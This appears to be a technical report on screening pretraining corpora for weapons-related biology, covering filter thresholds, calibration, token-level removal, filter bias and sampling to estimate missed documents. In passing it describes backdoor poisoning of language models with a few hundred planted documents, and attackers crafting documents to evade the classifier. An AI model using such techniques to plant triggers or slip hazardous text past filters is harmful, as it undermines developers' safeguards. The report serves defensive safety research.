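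Ordinary text can help a model learn from a missed document. General biology texts teach a model most of the words and concepts in a virology paper, so it may need to learn only a few new facts from the paper itself. Text about other subjects doesn't help a model learn a planted trigger in this way. A model that has learned no biology might therefore need more documents to pick up the virology than to pick up a trigger, while one that has learned a lot of biology might need fewer.

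The poisoning result applies more directly when someone is trying to get past the filter. An attacker could write target documents without the features the classifier detects and publish many copies. The filter would miss nearly all of them for the same reason, so a measured recall of 98% would be a poor guide to how many got through.

When in training a missed document appears probably matters too. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger. A missed document early in pretraining is followed by hundreds of billions of tokens that can weaken its effect, while one in the annealing data is followed by far fewer. This is a reason to filter the annealing data more strictly, although O'Brien and colleagues' four combinations show no clear benefit.

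### Unsafe images from a pool labelled safe

Image models provide another test of whether the share or the number of unsafe examples matters. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on sets of pictures with different shares of unsafe images, such as nudity and violence. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of which were meant to produce unsafe pictures.

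| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | None labelled unsafe | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The share of unsafe images in the training set predicted the rate of unsafe outputs much better than the number of unsafe images did. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in the large set and 26.2% in the small one. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the small set trained on each image about 26 times instead of three, which could have explained the difference. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained another model, with 0.6% unsafe images, for twice as long, and its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The training data made a difference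 only when prompts asked for unsafe content. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe whatever the training set.

The first row matters most for screening, because the model produced many unsafe pictures even though the labeller had found none in its training data. Missed images could explain this. Other classifiers, by majority vote, labelled about 1% of the supposedly safe pool unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues consider far too little to explain the outputs. That argument is weak on its own, since a labelled unsafe share of 1.2% raised the rate of unsafe outputs by four points. Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, trained a new model, and still got 13.6% unsafe outputs. A model trained on real web photographs, screened with the original labeller, produced 23.1%.

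The model can apparently combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. Screening its training set also doesn't remove what a ready-made component has already learned. Other developers had trained the model's text encoder, which interprets the prompt, on separate data. Replacing it with one built for safety reduced the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

A language model might likewise combine permitted biology material into an answer, but the image results can't show how often this would happen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, than for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. An unsafe picture often needs only common visual elements, while a laboratory method may depend on details that are hard to infer.

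### Training against the removed documents

A developer can also use the removed documents to make the subject harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of a corpus, then interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps for one step that lowered the probability the model gave to the most clearly medical of the removed documents.

Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. The trade-off was slightly worse performance on general and biology questions. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text.

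Suppression may partly make up for missed documents, but only if its effect spreads to similar text, because the model never trains against the missed documents themselves. Glarou and Jaggi found that the effect spread to medical papers and exams outside the training data, but they didn't vary the number of misses. Suppression also makes false positives more harmful, because the developer may both remove a harmless document and train the model against it.

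### What removal can certify

Even a perfect filter wouldn't guarantee that a model is slow to learn the missing subject. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a very small model. Its input $x$ is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is $x$ itself, and the model's answer is $ax$. If the developer releases it with $a = 0$, it always answers 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its squared-error loss is

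$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

The slope at $a = 0$ is −1, so a single training step of size 1 changes $a$ to 1, after which every answer is correct. Before that step, the model contained no information about the task, but its structure made the task very easy to learn. A screened language model could be in a similar position if the biology it keeps provides most of what it needs.

Rosati and colleagues also retested two of the Deep Ignorance models. They rewrote the models' parameters in a mathematically equivalent form, which leaves every answer unchanged but affects how quickly the models learn from further training. After that training, the filtered model answered the training questions about as well as the unfiltered one. It still scored about six points lower on questions held back for testing, but three runs per model are too few to tell whether that gap is real.

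In their paper's introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the original resistance an artefact of how the parameters were written, but in the discussion they limit that conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. They also say that filtering can still be useful. The filtered models still score low before any further training, but the result weakens the case for treating resistance in one set of tests as a guarantee.

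### Measuring how many misses are tolerable

A developer could measure how the effect of missed documents varies with their number by starting with a carefully screened corpus, adding back known numbers of target documents, and training a small model on each version. Shilov and colleagues plotted a similar curve for Spanish when they calculated leakage. None of these studies has done this for weapons-related biology.

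Small models tend to score near chance on difficult exams, which could hide the effect. Glarou and Jaggi therefore measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. That probability can rise well before the model starts to choose the right answer.

Training a model of 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At the speed reported in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, that is about 80 GPU-hours. Testing five different numbers of target documents, with three runs for each, would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one model.

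Repeating the experiment with twice as much harmless text would help show whether the harm depends on the absolute number of missed documents or on their share of the corpus. If the number matters, the same number of target documents should have about the same effect as before, whereas if the share matters, it should take about twice as many. The developer would still have to extrapolate to a much larger model. The documents put back should also resemble the ones the filter misses, since a review article and a forum post may teach a model very different amounts.

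## Choosing the threshold and the unit of removal

The best threshold for a filter depends on how bad it is to miss a target and how bad it is to remove a harmless document. If the developer can weigh these two errors against each other, a simple formula gives the threshold. The developer also has to choose how much text to remove at a time, because a filter can delete a few words and leave the rest of the document in the corpus.

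### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a document is a target, $C_f$ the cost of losing a harmless document and $C_m$ the cost of keeping a target. Removing the document is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of removal is $(1-p)C_f$. The expected cost of keeping it is $pC_m$. Removal is the cheaper choice when $pC_m > (1-p)C_f$, which rearranges to

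$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If keeping a target is as bad as losing a harmless document, the threshold is a 50% probability that the document is a target. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The developer should then remove a document even if it is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces similar reasoning in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer.

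The table below applies the rule to four possible thresholds for the example corpus. The third row is the filter from earlier sections, and the other three are invented for comparison. Losses are in units of one harmless document.

| Recall | False positive rate | Targets missed | Harmless documents removed | Total cost, ratio 1 to 1,000 | Total cost, ratio 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
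| 80% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 0.4 million | 8.4 million | 80.4 million |
| 95% | 0.4% | 2,000 | 1.6 million | 3.6 million | 21.6 million |
| 98% | 1% | 800 | 4.0 million | 4.8 million | 12.0 million |
| 99% | 3% | 400 | 12.0 million | 12.4 million | 16.0 million |

If the developer would accept deleting up to 1,000 harmless documents per target (a ratio of 1 to 1,000), the usual example filter removes too much. Going from 95% to 98% recall deletes about 2,000 harmless documents for each additional target. The average of 102 per target hides this because the easy targets bring it down. The developer should look at how many harmless documents are deleted to remove the last few targets.

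When the cost ratio is above about 1 to 10,000, the threshold falls below the prevalence of targets in the example corpus. Under the rule, the developer should then remove even documents about which the classifier provides no information, and keep only those that look safer than average. A developer who believes that a missed target is a million times worse than a lost web page should probably build the corpus from trusted sources instead of screening a web crawl.

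*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* also recommends a separate threshold for each document when the losses from misclassification differ between documents. If a harmless biology paper is worth as much as 20 ordinary web pages, its threshold at the same value of $C_m$ rises from 0.1% to about 2%.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule requires a real probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) defines a calibrated classifier as one whose scores match observed frequencies. For example, of the emails that such a classifier gives a 70% chance of being spam, 70% should be spam.

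A classifier can be calibrated on its test set and still give misleading scores on a corpus, because the share of targets is different. To correct a score $s$, the developer multiplies its odds by the odds of a target in the corpus and divides by the odds of a target in the test set:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the prevalence in the corpus and $\pi_t$ the share of targets in the test set. If half the test documents are targets, scores translate to the example corpus as follows:

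| Score | Probability that the document is a target |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.91 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

If keeping a target document is 1,000 times as bad as removing a non-target, the developer should therefore remove documents that score above 0.91. Applying the 0.1% threshold to the uncorrected scores would delete documents with as little as a 1 in 10 million chance of being targets.

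This correction works only if the scores were accurate on the test set and the harmless documents there resemble those in the corpus. Test sets for screening often don't meet the second condition because they contain far more biology than the web does. Silva Filho and colleagues cover changes in prevalence and in how much each kind of error matters, but not other differences between test data and real data.

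A safer method is to label a sample of real documents, measure the share of targets in each score range, and fit a curve that converts scores to expected shares. This is usually an S-shaped logistic curve. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, it suits scores that bunch around the middle but can make an overconfident classifier worse. They recommend a more flexible curve for that case.

When targets are rare, measuring how often they occur takes a large sample. Near the 0.1% threshold, only about 1 document in 1,000 is a target, so a sample of 10,000 documents from that range would contain about 10 targets on average, but could easily contain 5 or 15 by chance.

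The developer could skip calibration, try many thresholds on labelled documents, and choose the one with the lowest total cost. The labelled documents must resemble the corpus, and the developer has to repeat the search whenever the prevalence or the costs change, whereas calibrated scores need only a new threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that fixed cost thresholds can't guarantee error rates when the probabilities are poorly calibrated, and that they force a decision on every case. A developer screening a corpus can instead send uncertain documents to a classifier that uses more compute.

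Scores depend heavily on the classifier and its training data, so thresholds from different projects aren't comparable. Readers can't tell from the thresholds alone whether Anthropic's filter (0.939) removed more than the one O'Brien and colleagues used (0.0105), although 0.939 looks like a much higher bar for deletion.

### When the cost of a miss depends on other misses

The formula counts each document separately, so it treats 800 missed targets as 800 times as harmful as one. That is doubtful when several documents contain the same information.

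Consider again the 1,000 facts that each appear in 40 target documents, and suppose that a model can learn a fact from a single document. If the filter misses documents at random, the number of facts left in the corpus changes like this:

| Recall | Targets missed | Facts left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,000 | 985 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 871 |
| 98% | 800 | 554 |
| 99% | 400 | 331 |
| 99.5% | 200 | 182 |

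Raising recall from 90% to 95% catches 2,000 more documents and eliminates 114 facts, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% catches only 200 more documents but eliminates 149 facts. The second increase eliminates about 13 times as many facts per document, so no single value of $C_m$ is right for both.

The pattern can reverse if a model needs many examples to learn something. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents created a trigger and 100 did not. Once fewer documents remain than the model needs, removing more has no further effect.

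Losing many harmless texts can do more damage than the sum of losing each one alone, because false positives cluster around the target and can remove most of what the corpus contains on one subject.

A developer can still use the formula to find a starting threshold, but has to train models on the text that remains after filtering to learn the threshold's total effect.

### Anthropic's threshold sweep

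Chen and colleagues filtered data at several thresholds with the small classifier they had chosen. For each threshold, they compared a model trained from scratch on the filtered data with one trained from scratch on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered documents from a larger initial pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

Their main measure was accuracy on WMDP. Guessing scores 25%, so they compared how far each model scored above that:

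$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with filtering} - 25\%}{\text{accuracy without filtering} - 25\%}$$

At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The margin over guessing fell by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

The filtered model answered only about 3 fewer questions correctly out of every 100. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model knew about 8%. The reported uncertainty is 0.4 points for each score, so the drop is probably real, but the filtered model kept two thirds of an already small advantage over random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues saw larger drops with their filters, although they used different models and questions.

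Chen and colleagues found no significant loss at this threshold on any of their tests of harmless capabilities, which covered general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, and predicting ordinary prose and computer code. The mathematics results were noisy across the whole range of thresholds, with filtering appearing to help at some settings and hurt at others.

Chen and colleagues compared filters on the chemistry and biology questions because natural science was the area most at risk from an overly aggressive filter. A developer who checked only average general knowledge could miss damage in this area, because science questions are a small part of most general tests.

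The chosen threshold may look slightly better than it is, since its results come from the same tests used in the sweep. A second set of questions would give a fairer estimate. Chen and colleagues also don't report what share of their data they removed, so it is hard to judge how much harmless text they lost to get the 2.9-point drop. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that missing figures like this make it hard to compare filters. It also lists as an open question whether filtering works for harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

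### Removing words instead of documents

Chen and colleagues removed whole documents, which discards a lot of harmless text when only part of a document is a problem. Rathi and Radford measured this with their medical filter. In the documents that their document classifier marked as medical, only half of the tokens were medical according to their token-level labels. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter also leaves many short medical passages in place.

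Their alternative gives every token its own score and removes only those above the threshold. They tried two ways of doing this:

- **Masking** leaves the flagged tokens in the text, but the training program makes no adjustments based on how well the model predicts them.
- **Replacement** also swaps each flagged token for a placeholder, so the model never reads the original.

Suppose the filter flags "ibuprofen" in the sentence "She took ibuprofen for her headache." With masking, the model doesn't learn to predict "ibuprofen", but the word remains in its input while it learns to predict the rest of the sentence, so it may still learn the word's meaning. Replacing the word prevents this but leaves a gap that makes the surrounding text harder to follow.

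To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford set their classifiers to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting, and tested how well the models predicted medical and biology papers. When the two methods worsened prediction of medical papers equally, the models trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better.

The difference in compute slowdown was much larger. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token replacement and about 30-fold for document filtering.

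The 7,000-fold figure probably exaggerates the practical difference, because token filtering removes training on the very predictions that the test measures. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this advantage and therefore also tested their largest models on questions. On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of those exams and on medical questions from MMLU. They did about as well as the document-filtered model on the subjects they were meant to keep. Token filtering did slightly reduce biology scores.

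The difference was clearer when the models had to write answers to common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and marked far fewer as correct for the token-filtered models than for the unfiltered one. The paper reports a tenfold reduction in one place and up to twentyfold in another. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model did mention contaminated food.

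Token replacement also made the subject harder to relearn. At the largest model size, restoring medical ability after document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as restoring it after a leading unlearning method. Compared with the same unlearning method, it took 3 times as many tokens after masking and 13 times as many after replacement.

Glarou and Jaggi found a different trade-off when they trained models against medical text. Targeting only medical tokens damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than targeting whole documents, but it made the models easier to retrain on medicine. They suggest that errors in their token labels may explain part of this. Their method lowers the probability the model assigns to medical text instead of leaving that text out of training, so the result doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's, but it is a reason not to assume that smaller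 units are always better.

### Using a loose threshold with a weak classifier

Token filtering still needs a threshold. Rathi and Radford used the one with the highest F1 for their main results. To test what happens when the filter removes much more, they also trained models of up to 521 million parameters with masking at a range of thresholds.

Aggressive filtering made every model worse at both medical and other text. But among models trained on aggressively filtered text, larger ones came closer to the goal of poor medical ability and good general ability. Rathi and Radford think this is because aggressive filtering removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn most harmless abilities from what remains. A developer with a mediocre classifier could therefore compensate by removing more text and training a larger model.

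A loose filter is less attractive when targets are rare. Medical text made up a large part of Rathi and Radford's corpus, so even a loose filter removed a lot of the text they were targeting. In the example corpus, removing 20% of documents would take out 80 million, of which at most 40,000 could be targets. That might be acceptable if the developer has more text than the model needs, but it would discard a lot of other text to catch a few hundred extra targets.

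Filtering also has to begin early to be fully effective. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, masking became about ten times less effective by their compute measure.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

An answer that attributes botulism to social media doesn't help an attacker, but it could mislead an ordinary user. A developer would probably prefer the model to decline the question. Refusal might be harder to teach after filtering, since the model has learned less about what it is supposed to refuse.

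Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests normally. The results depended on how they had filtered the corpus:

| Filtering | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Token masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Almost none |
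| Whole documents | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Frequent |

Their explanation is that the model can learn to refuse text that looks unfamiliar, and after token replacement, medical words are almost the only ones that do. This would also explain why, in their tests, token-filtered models could separate medical text from other text but were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore have trouble getting the model to discuss one and refuse the other.

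It isn't clear how well token filtering would work for weapons-related biology. Medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, but a dangerous procedure might consist mostly of ordinary laboratory steps in a particular order. Removing the pathogen's name could leave the rest of the method intact. For text like that, removing the whole passage or document may be safer.

Some developers already remove parts of documents for other purposes. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes both redacting and removing some content.

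### A corpus with almost no targets

Li and colleagues show how much harmless text a very strict filter can remove. For *LittleLearner*, they set out to remove any text above elementary school level, and they checked their filter on two collections of school texts with known grade levels.

The filter kept none of the advanced passages in one collection and 2.48% of 6,000 in the other. The researchers read the advanced passages that got through and found only three with concepts that were clearly too advanced. But the filter kept only 35–42% of the passages that were suitable for elementary school. Its recall for advanced passages was therefore at least 97.5%, and its false positive rate was 58–65%.

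In the first collection, the suitable passages that the filter removed had a median length of 205 words, compared with 115 for those it kept, and their sentences were much longer. The resulting corpus is therefore simpler than real elementary school reading, as well as smaller.

Li and colleagues could accept this loss because they started with far more text than they needed. Even after most of the filtering, they had about 100 billion tokens for a planned training run of 80 billion. They cut the surplus by removing documents with words typical of advanced text, rather than discarding documents at random. When a developer has more text than the model will train on, losing an ordinary harmless document matters very little, so a lower threshold makes sense. The same false positive rate would remove around 240 million documents from the example corpus, which has no surplus.

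The strict boundary limited what the model could do. Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the filtered 5-billion-parameter model solved fewer than half as many eighth-grade maths problems as a model trained on unfiltered text. Further training that included advanced problems didn't close the gap.

### Whose text a filter removes

False positives can also consist mainly of text by or about particular groups of people. For example, C4, a public corpus made from a 2019 web crawl, excludes any page containing a word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this filter disproportionately removed African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities.

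The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, so a developer who counted only documents would have badly underestimated the loss.

Later filters have similar problems. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. A list of slurs, however, flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often than those mentioning cisgender people.

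Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. This figure can't be used as an estimate for a whole corpus, because the researchers chose many sentences on which their automatic systems disagreed, and the annotators were linguistics students who agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.46).

Over-removal may also make the model perform worse for the affected community. Stranisci and colleagues cite *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) as evidence that filtering on identity terms can have this effect.

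These filters screened for obscenity and toxicity, so the figures don't transfer directly to a filter for weapons-related biology. Such a filter could have a similar problem, such as removing much of a corpus's text about countries with frequent disease outbreaks. A developer could detect this by measuring the false positive rate separately for regions, dialects and subjects, and then use a higher threshold where harmless text is scarce, in line with the cost formula.

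### When bad text is useful

Even text that a developer rightly considers toxic may have some value. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%.

Training on more 4chan text made the models' uncorrected output more toxic, but also made the toxicity easier to remove. The researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with toxic text and shifted the models away from them during generation. With this correction, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none. When the correction was strong, toxicity fell and then rose again as the share of 4chan text increased.

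This is probably because a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it without disturbing much else. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity also recognised toxic text better when the model had been trained on 4chan. The argument for keeping toxic text in the training data is weaker for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can switch off the suppression and use the more toxic model underneath.

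The result seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that token replacement made refusals easier to teach. They argue that the two tasks are different. A model can recognise medicine by its unfamiliar vocabulary if the filter has removed the medical terms, but a model trained without toxic posts has still seen most of their words in other contexts, so it can't recognise toxicity this way. The case for keeping some toxic text therefore doesn't extend easily to laboratory methods. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

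### Does unfiltered text win in the end?

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) challenge filtering more broadly. They found that with enough compute, a model trained on raw web text outperforms one trained on carefully selected text.

One study applied five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text, to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. It then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as needed. The models were scored on how well they predicted cleaner web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks. For small models, training on filtered text gave better results than training on the unfiltered sample with most of the filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually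 gave better results than all five filtered versions.

When Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order to the training data, the larger models eventually did better than without them. Such a document still shows which words tend to occur together.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to estimate when training on an unfiltered crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on its filtered version. They put the crossover at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited, and they expect false statements that look like good text to do harm at any scale.

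The finding applies only partly to hazard filters. A quality filter is meant to make a model better in general, so it has failed if the model does better without it, whereas a hazard filter is meant to make the model worse at one subject. If large models can learn something useful even from scrambled web pages, they can probably learn from a few badly written hazardous documents, which is an argument for stricter hazard filtering.

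The filters that Mohri and colleagues tested also discarded far more text, between half and 98% of their sample, whereas the example filter discards 1%. Losing that 1% would probably make little difference to a model's general ability.

The result does apply to the value of harmless text. If compute grows faster than the supply of text, developers will have less text to spare and $C_f$ will rise. The cost formula would then give a higher threshold, unless the cost of a missed target rises as well.

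Training on raw web text would also make screening harder. One standard set of quality filters kept only 13% of the sample, so without them a developer would have nearly eight times as much text to screen. Much of it would be in other languages, since the English filter alone removed 72%. A classifier trained on English documents would need new labels for that text, and the developer would have to recalibrate its scores before choosing a threshold.

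## Estimating how many target documents got through

Reading the documents that a filter removed shows its precision but not its recall. If a labeller reads 10,000 flagged documents from the example corpus and finds 97 targets, precision is about 1% and the filter caught roughly 39,000 targets. If the corpus started with 40,000 targets, recall is 98%. If it started with 400,000, recall is about 10%, but the flagged documents would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to look for targets in the documents the filter kept.

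Lawyers have been checking what their searches miss for years, although their targets are much more common.

### How lawyers check discarded documents

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company may have to search millions of emails. Its lawyers usually do this with keywords or a classifier.

Judging such a search only by what it finds can badly underestimate what it missed. *WorkCo, Inc. v. LiquiFi, Inc* (Laster and Emory, 2025) describes a company that reviewed over 12,000 documents and handed over 332. It also tried its opponent's keywords on documents from earlier months, found that fewer than 1% of the results were relevant, and concluded that there was little to find. Random sampling later showed that 2.5–3% of all its documents were relevant. The company had handed over fewer than 4% of the relevant documents, and a better search produced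 more than 8,000.

The usual safeguard is an elusion test, in which a reviewer reads a random sample of the documents the search left behind (the null set). The share that are relevant is the elusion rate, the legal name for the residual rate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), approved this test for a keyword search in a dispute over drug prices. The drug company objected to the cost but gave no evidence that it would be high. The court reasoned that every search misses some relevant documents and that a random sample can show how many.

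The plaintiffs wanted a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to describing samples this way and says that lawyers who use those words simply mean a random sample of 2,400 documents.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent case, Favro gives 2% as an example of a rate below which the two sides might agree to stop searching. The example corpus would pass that test before any screening, because only 0.01% of its documents are targets.

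In that case, a reviewer read a sample of 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. Favro estimated that the search had missed about 530 relevant documents among the 662,502 discarded. With only two found, the plausible range is about 70 to 2,000. The other side then proposed one more search, based on two people's names, which found 28 documents. All were relevant, and none had been in the sample.

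Favro saw this as a reason to doubt the elusion test. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the null set, so even a perfectly random sample would have had an 89% chance of missing all 28 documents. The test could give a rough total, but its sample was far too small to reliably find a particular group of documents.

Favro was also concerned that the null set included a great many emails from outside the agreed dates, which made the elusion rate look lower. A developer could similarly halve a corpus's residual rate by adding 400 million clean documents, without removing any target documents.

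### Sampling every part of the retained pile

Lawyers have also learned that a sample can come from too narrow a set of documents. In many reviews, a classifier picks out likely documents and people then accept or reject them. The discarded documents include some that a person rejected and many that nobody read, but the sample for the elusion test is often drawn only from the unread ones.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented review of 5 million documents. Reviewers accept 250,000, reject 750,000 and never see the other 4 million. Sampling only the unread documents gives an estimated recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups lowers the estimate to 37%, mainly because it counts about 300,000 relevant documents that the reviewers wrongly rejected. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, works for an e-discovery company and advises plaintiffs,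 who benefit from stricter checks. However, he cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which the elusion test gave 100% recall and a random sample of the whole collection gave 64%.

Some judges now require the wider sample. In a case about insulin prices, a company wanted its check to leave out documents that had gone through quality control, but the judge ordered it to sample the full collection, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). The judge also accepted a recall target of 70% or higher, far below the example filter's 98%. Lawyers still argue over how to validate keywords and classifiers, and the two sides in another case had not agreed on a method as of July 2026, according to their *Joint Status Report* (2026).

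A filter chain creates the same risk. In the earlier example of a keyword list followed by a classifier, the list missed 720 targets and the classifier then let through another 1,964.

| Part of the retained pile | Documents | Targets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagged by the list | 366 million | 720 | 1 in 509,000 |
| Flagged by the list, cleared by the classifier | 32 million | 1,964 | 1 in 16,000 |

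A developer who sampled only the documents that the list never flagged would estimate the chain's recall at 98.2%, but it is 93.3%. Checking the cleared documents also takes much less work, because targets are about 30 times as common among them as among the unflagged ones.

### When a sample contains no targets

A random sample of the retained pile will often contain no targets at all. That doesn't mean the pile is clean, but it does limit how many targets are likely to be there. If a share $r$ of the documents are targets, the chance that $n$ random documents include none is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

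$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $r$ is small, $\ln(1-r)$ is very close to $-r$, so

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above $3/n$, a sample of $n$ documents would have less than a 5% chance of containing no target documents. Medical researchers have discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it to set an upper bound on the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might conclude that an operation is safe because they have had no deaths in a series of them.

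For the example corpus, the rule gives these limits:

| Clean random sample | Upper bound on the residual rate | Upper bound on missed targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1 in 800 | 495,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 119,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 11,900 |
| 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 | 790 |

The filter missed 800 targets among 396 million retained documents, or about 1 in 500,000. To support that figure, a sample with no targets would need to contain about 1.5 million documents. At one minute per document, an expert would need 25,000 hours to read them. Screening them with the cheapest prompted Gemini setup would cost about $2,100, but its mistakes would cause a different problem.

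If the filter missed 800 targets, even a sample of 1.5 million documents would contain three on average and would have only a 5% chance of containing none. If the developer found three, the upper bound would rise to about $7.75/n$, or roughly 2,050 missed targets. A sample with no targets would be likely only if the filter had missed far fewer than 800. With 80 misses, for example, the chance would be about 74%.

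The bound is also a poor estimate of the actual number. A clean sample of 10,000 gives an upper limit of 119,000 missed targets, three times the number in the whole corpus. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such cautious limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the sample with whatever else is known. A developer who put 119,000 misses into a cost calculation might choose a much stricter filter than the evidence justifies.

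To turn a bound on misses into a bound on recall, the developer also needs the number of targets the filter caught. The 97 targets found among 10,000 flagged documents put that number between about 31,000 and 47,000. With at most 790 misses, recall is at least 97.5% if the filter caught 31,000 targets and at least 98.3% if it caught 47,000. The number of misses is much more uncertain than the number of catches. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, notes that single-number estimates are generally least reliable for large groups of documents with few relevant ones, and recommends reporting a range.

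Sampling the whole corpus before filtering has the same problem. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a sample with about 385 relevant documents. To include that many, the sample would need about 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant, and about 3.85 million in the example corpus.

### Sampling by classifier score

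The developer can find a missed target with far fewer checks by sampling from the retained documents that the classifier scored highest, because many of the missed targets probably scored just below the threshold. Suppose 90% of the missed targets, or 720, are in the highest-scoring 0.1% of the retained pile. That group has about 396,000 documents, so about 1 in 550 is a target. A random sample of 1,650 documents from the group has a 95% chance of containing at least one target. A random sample of the whole pile would need to be about 900 times larger to have the same chance.

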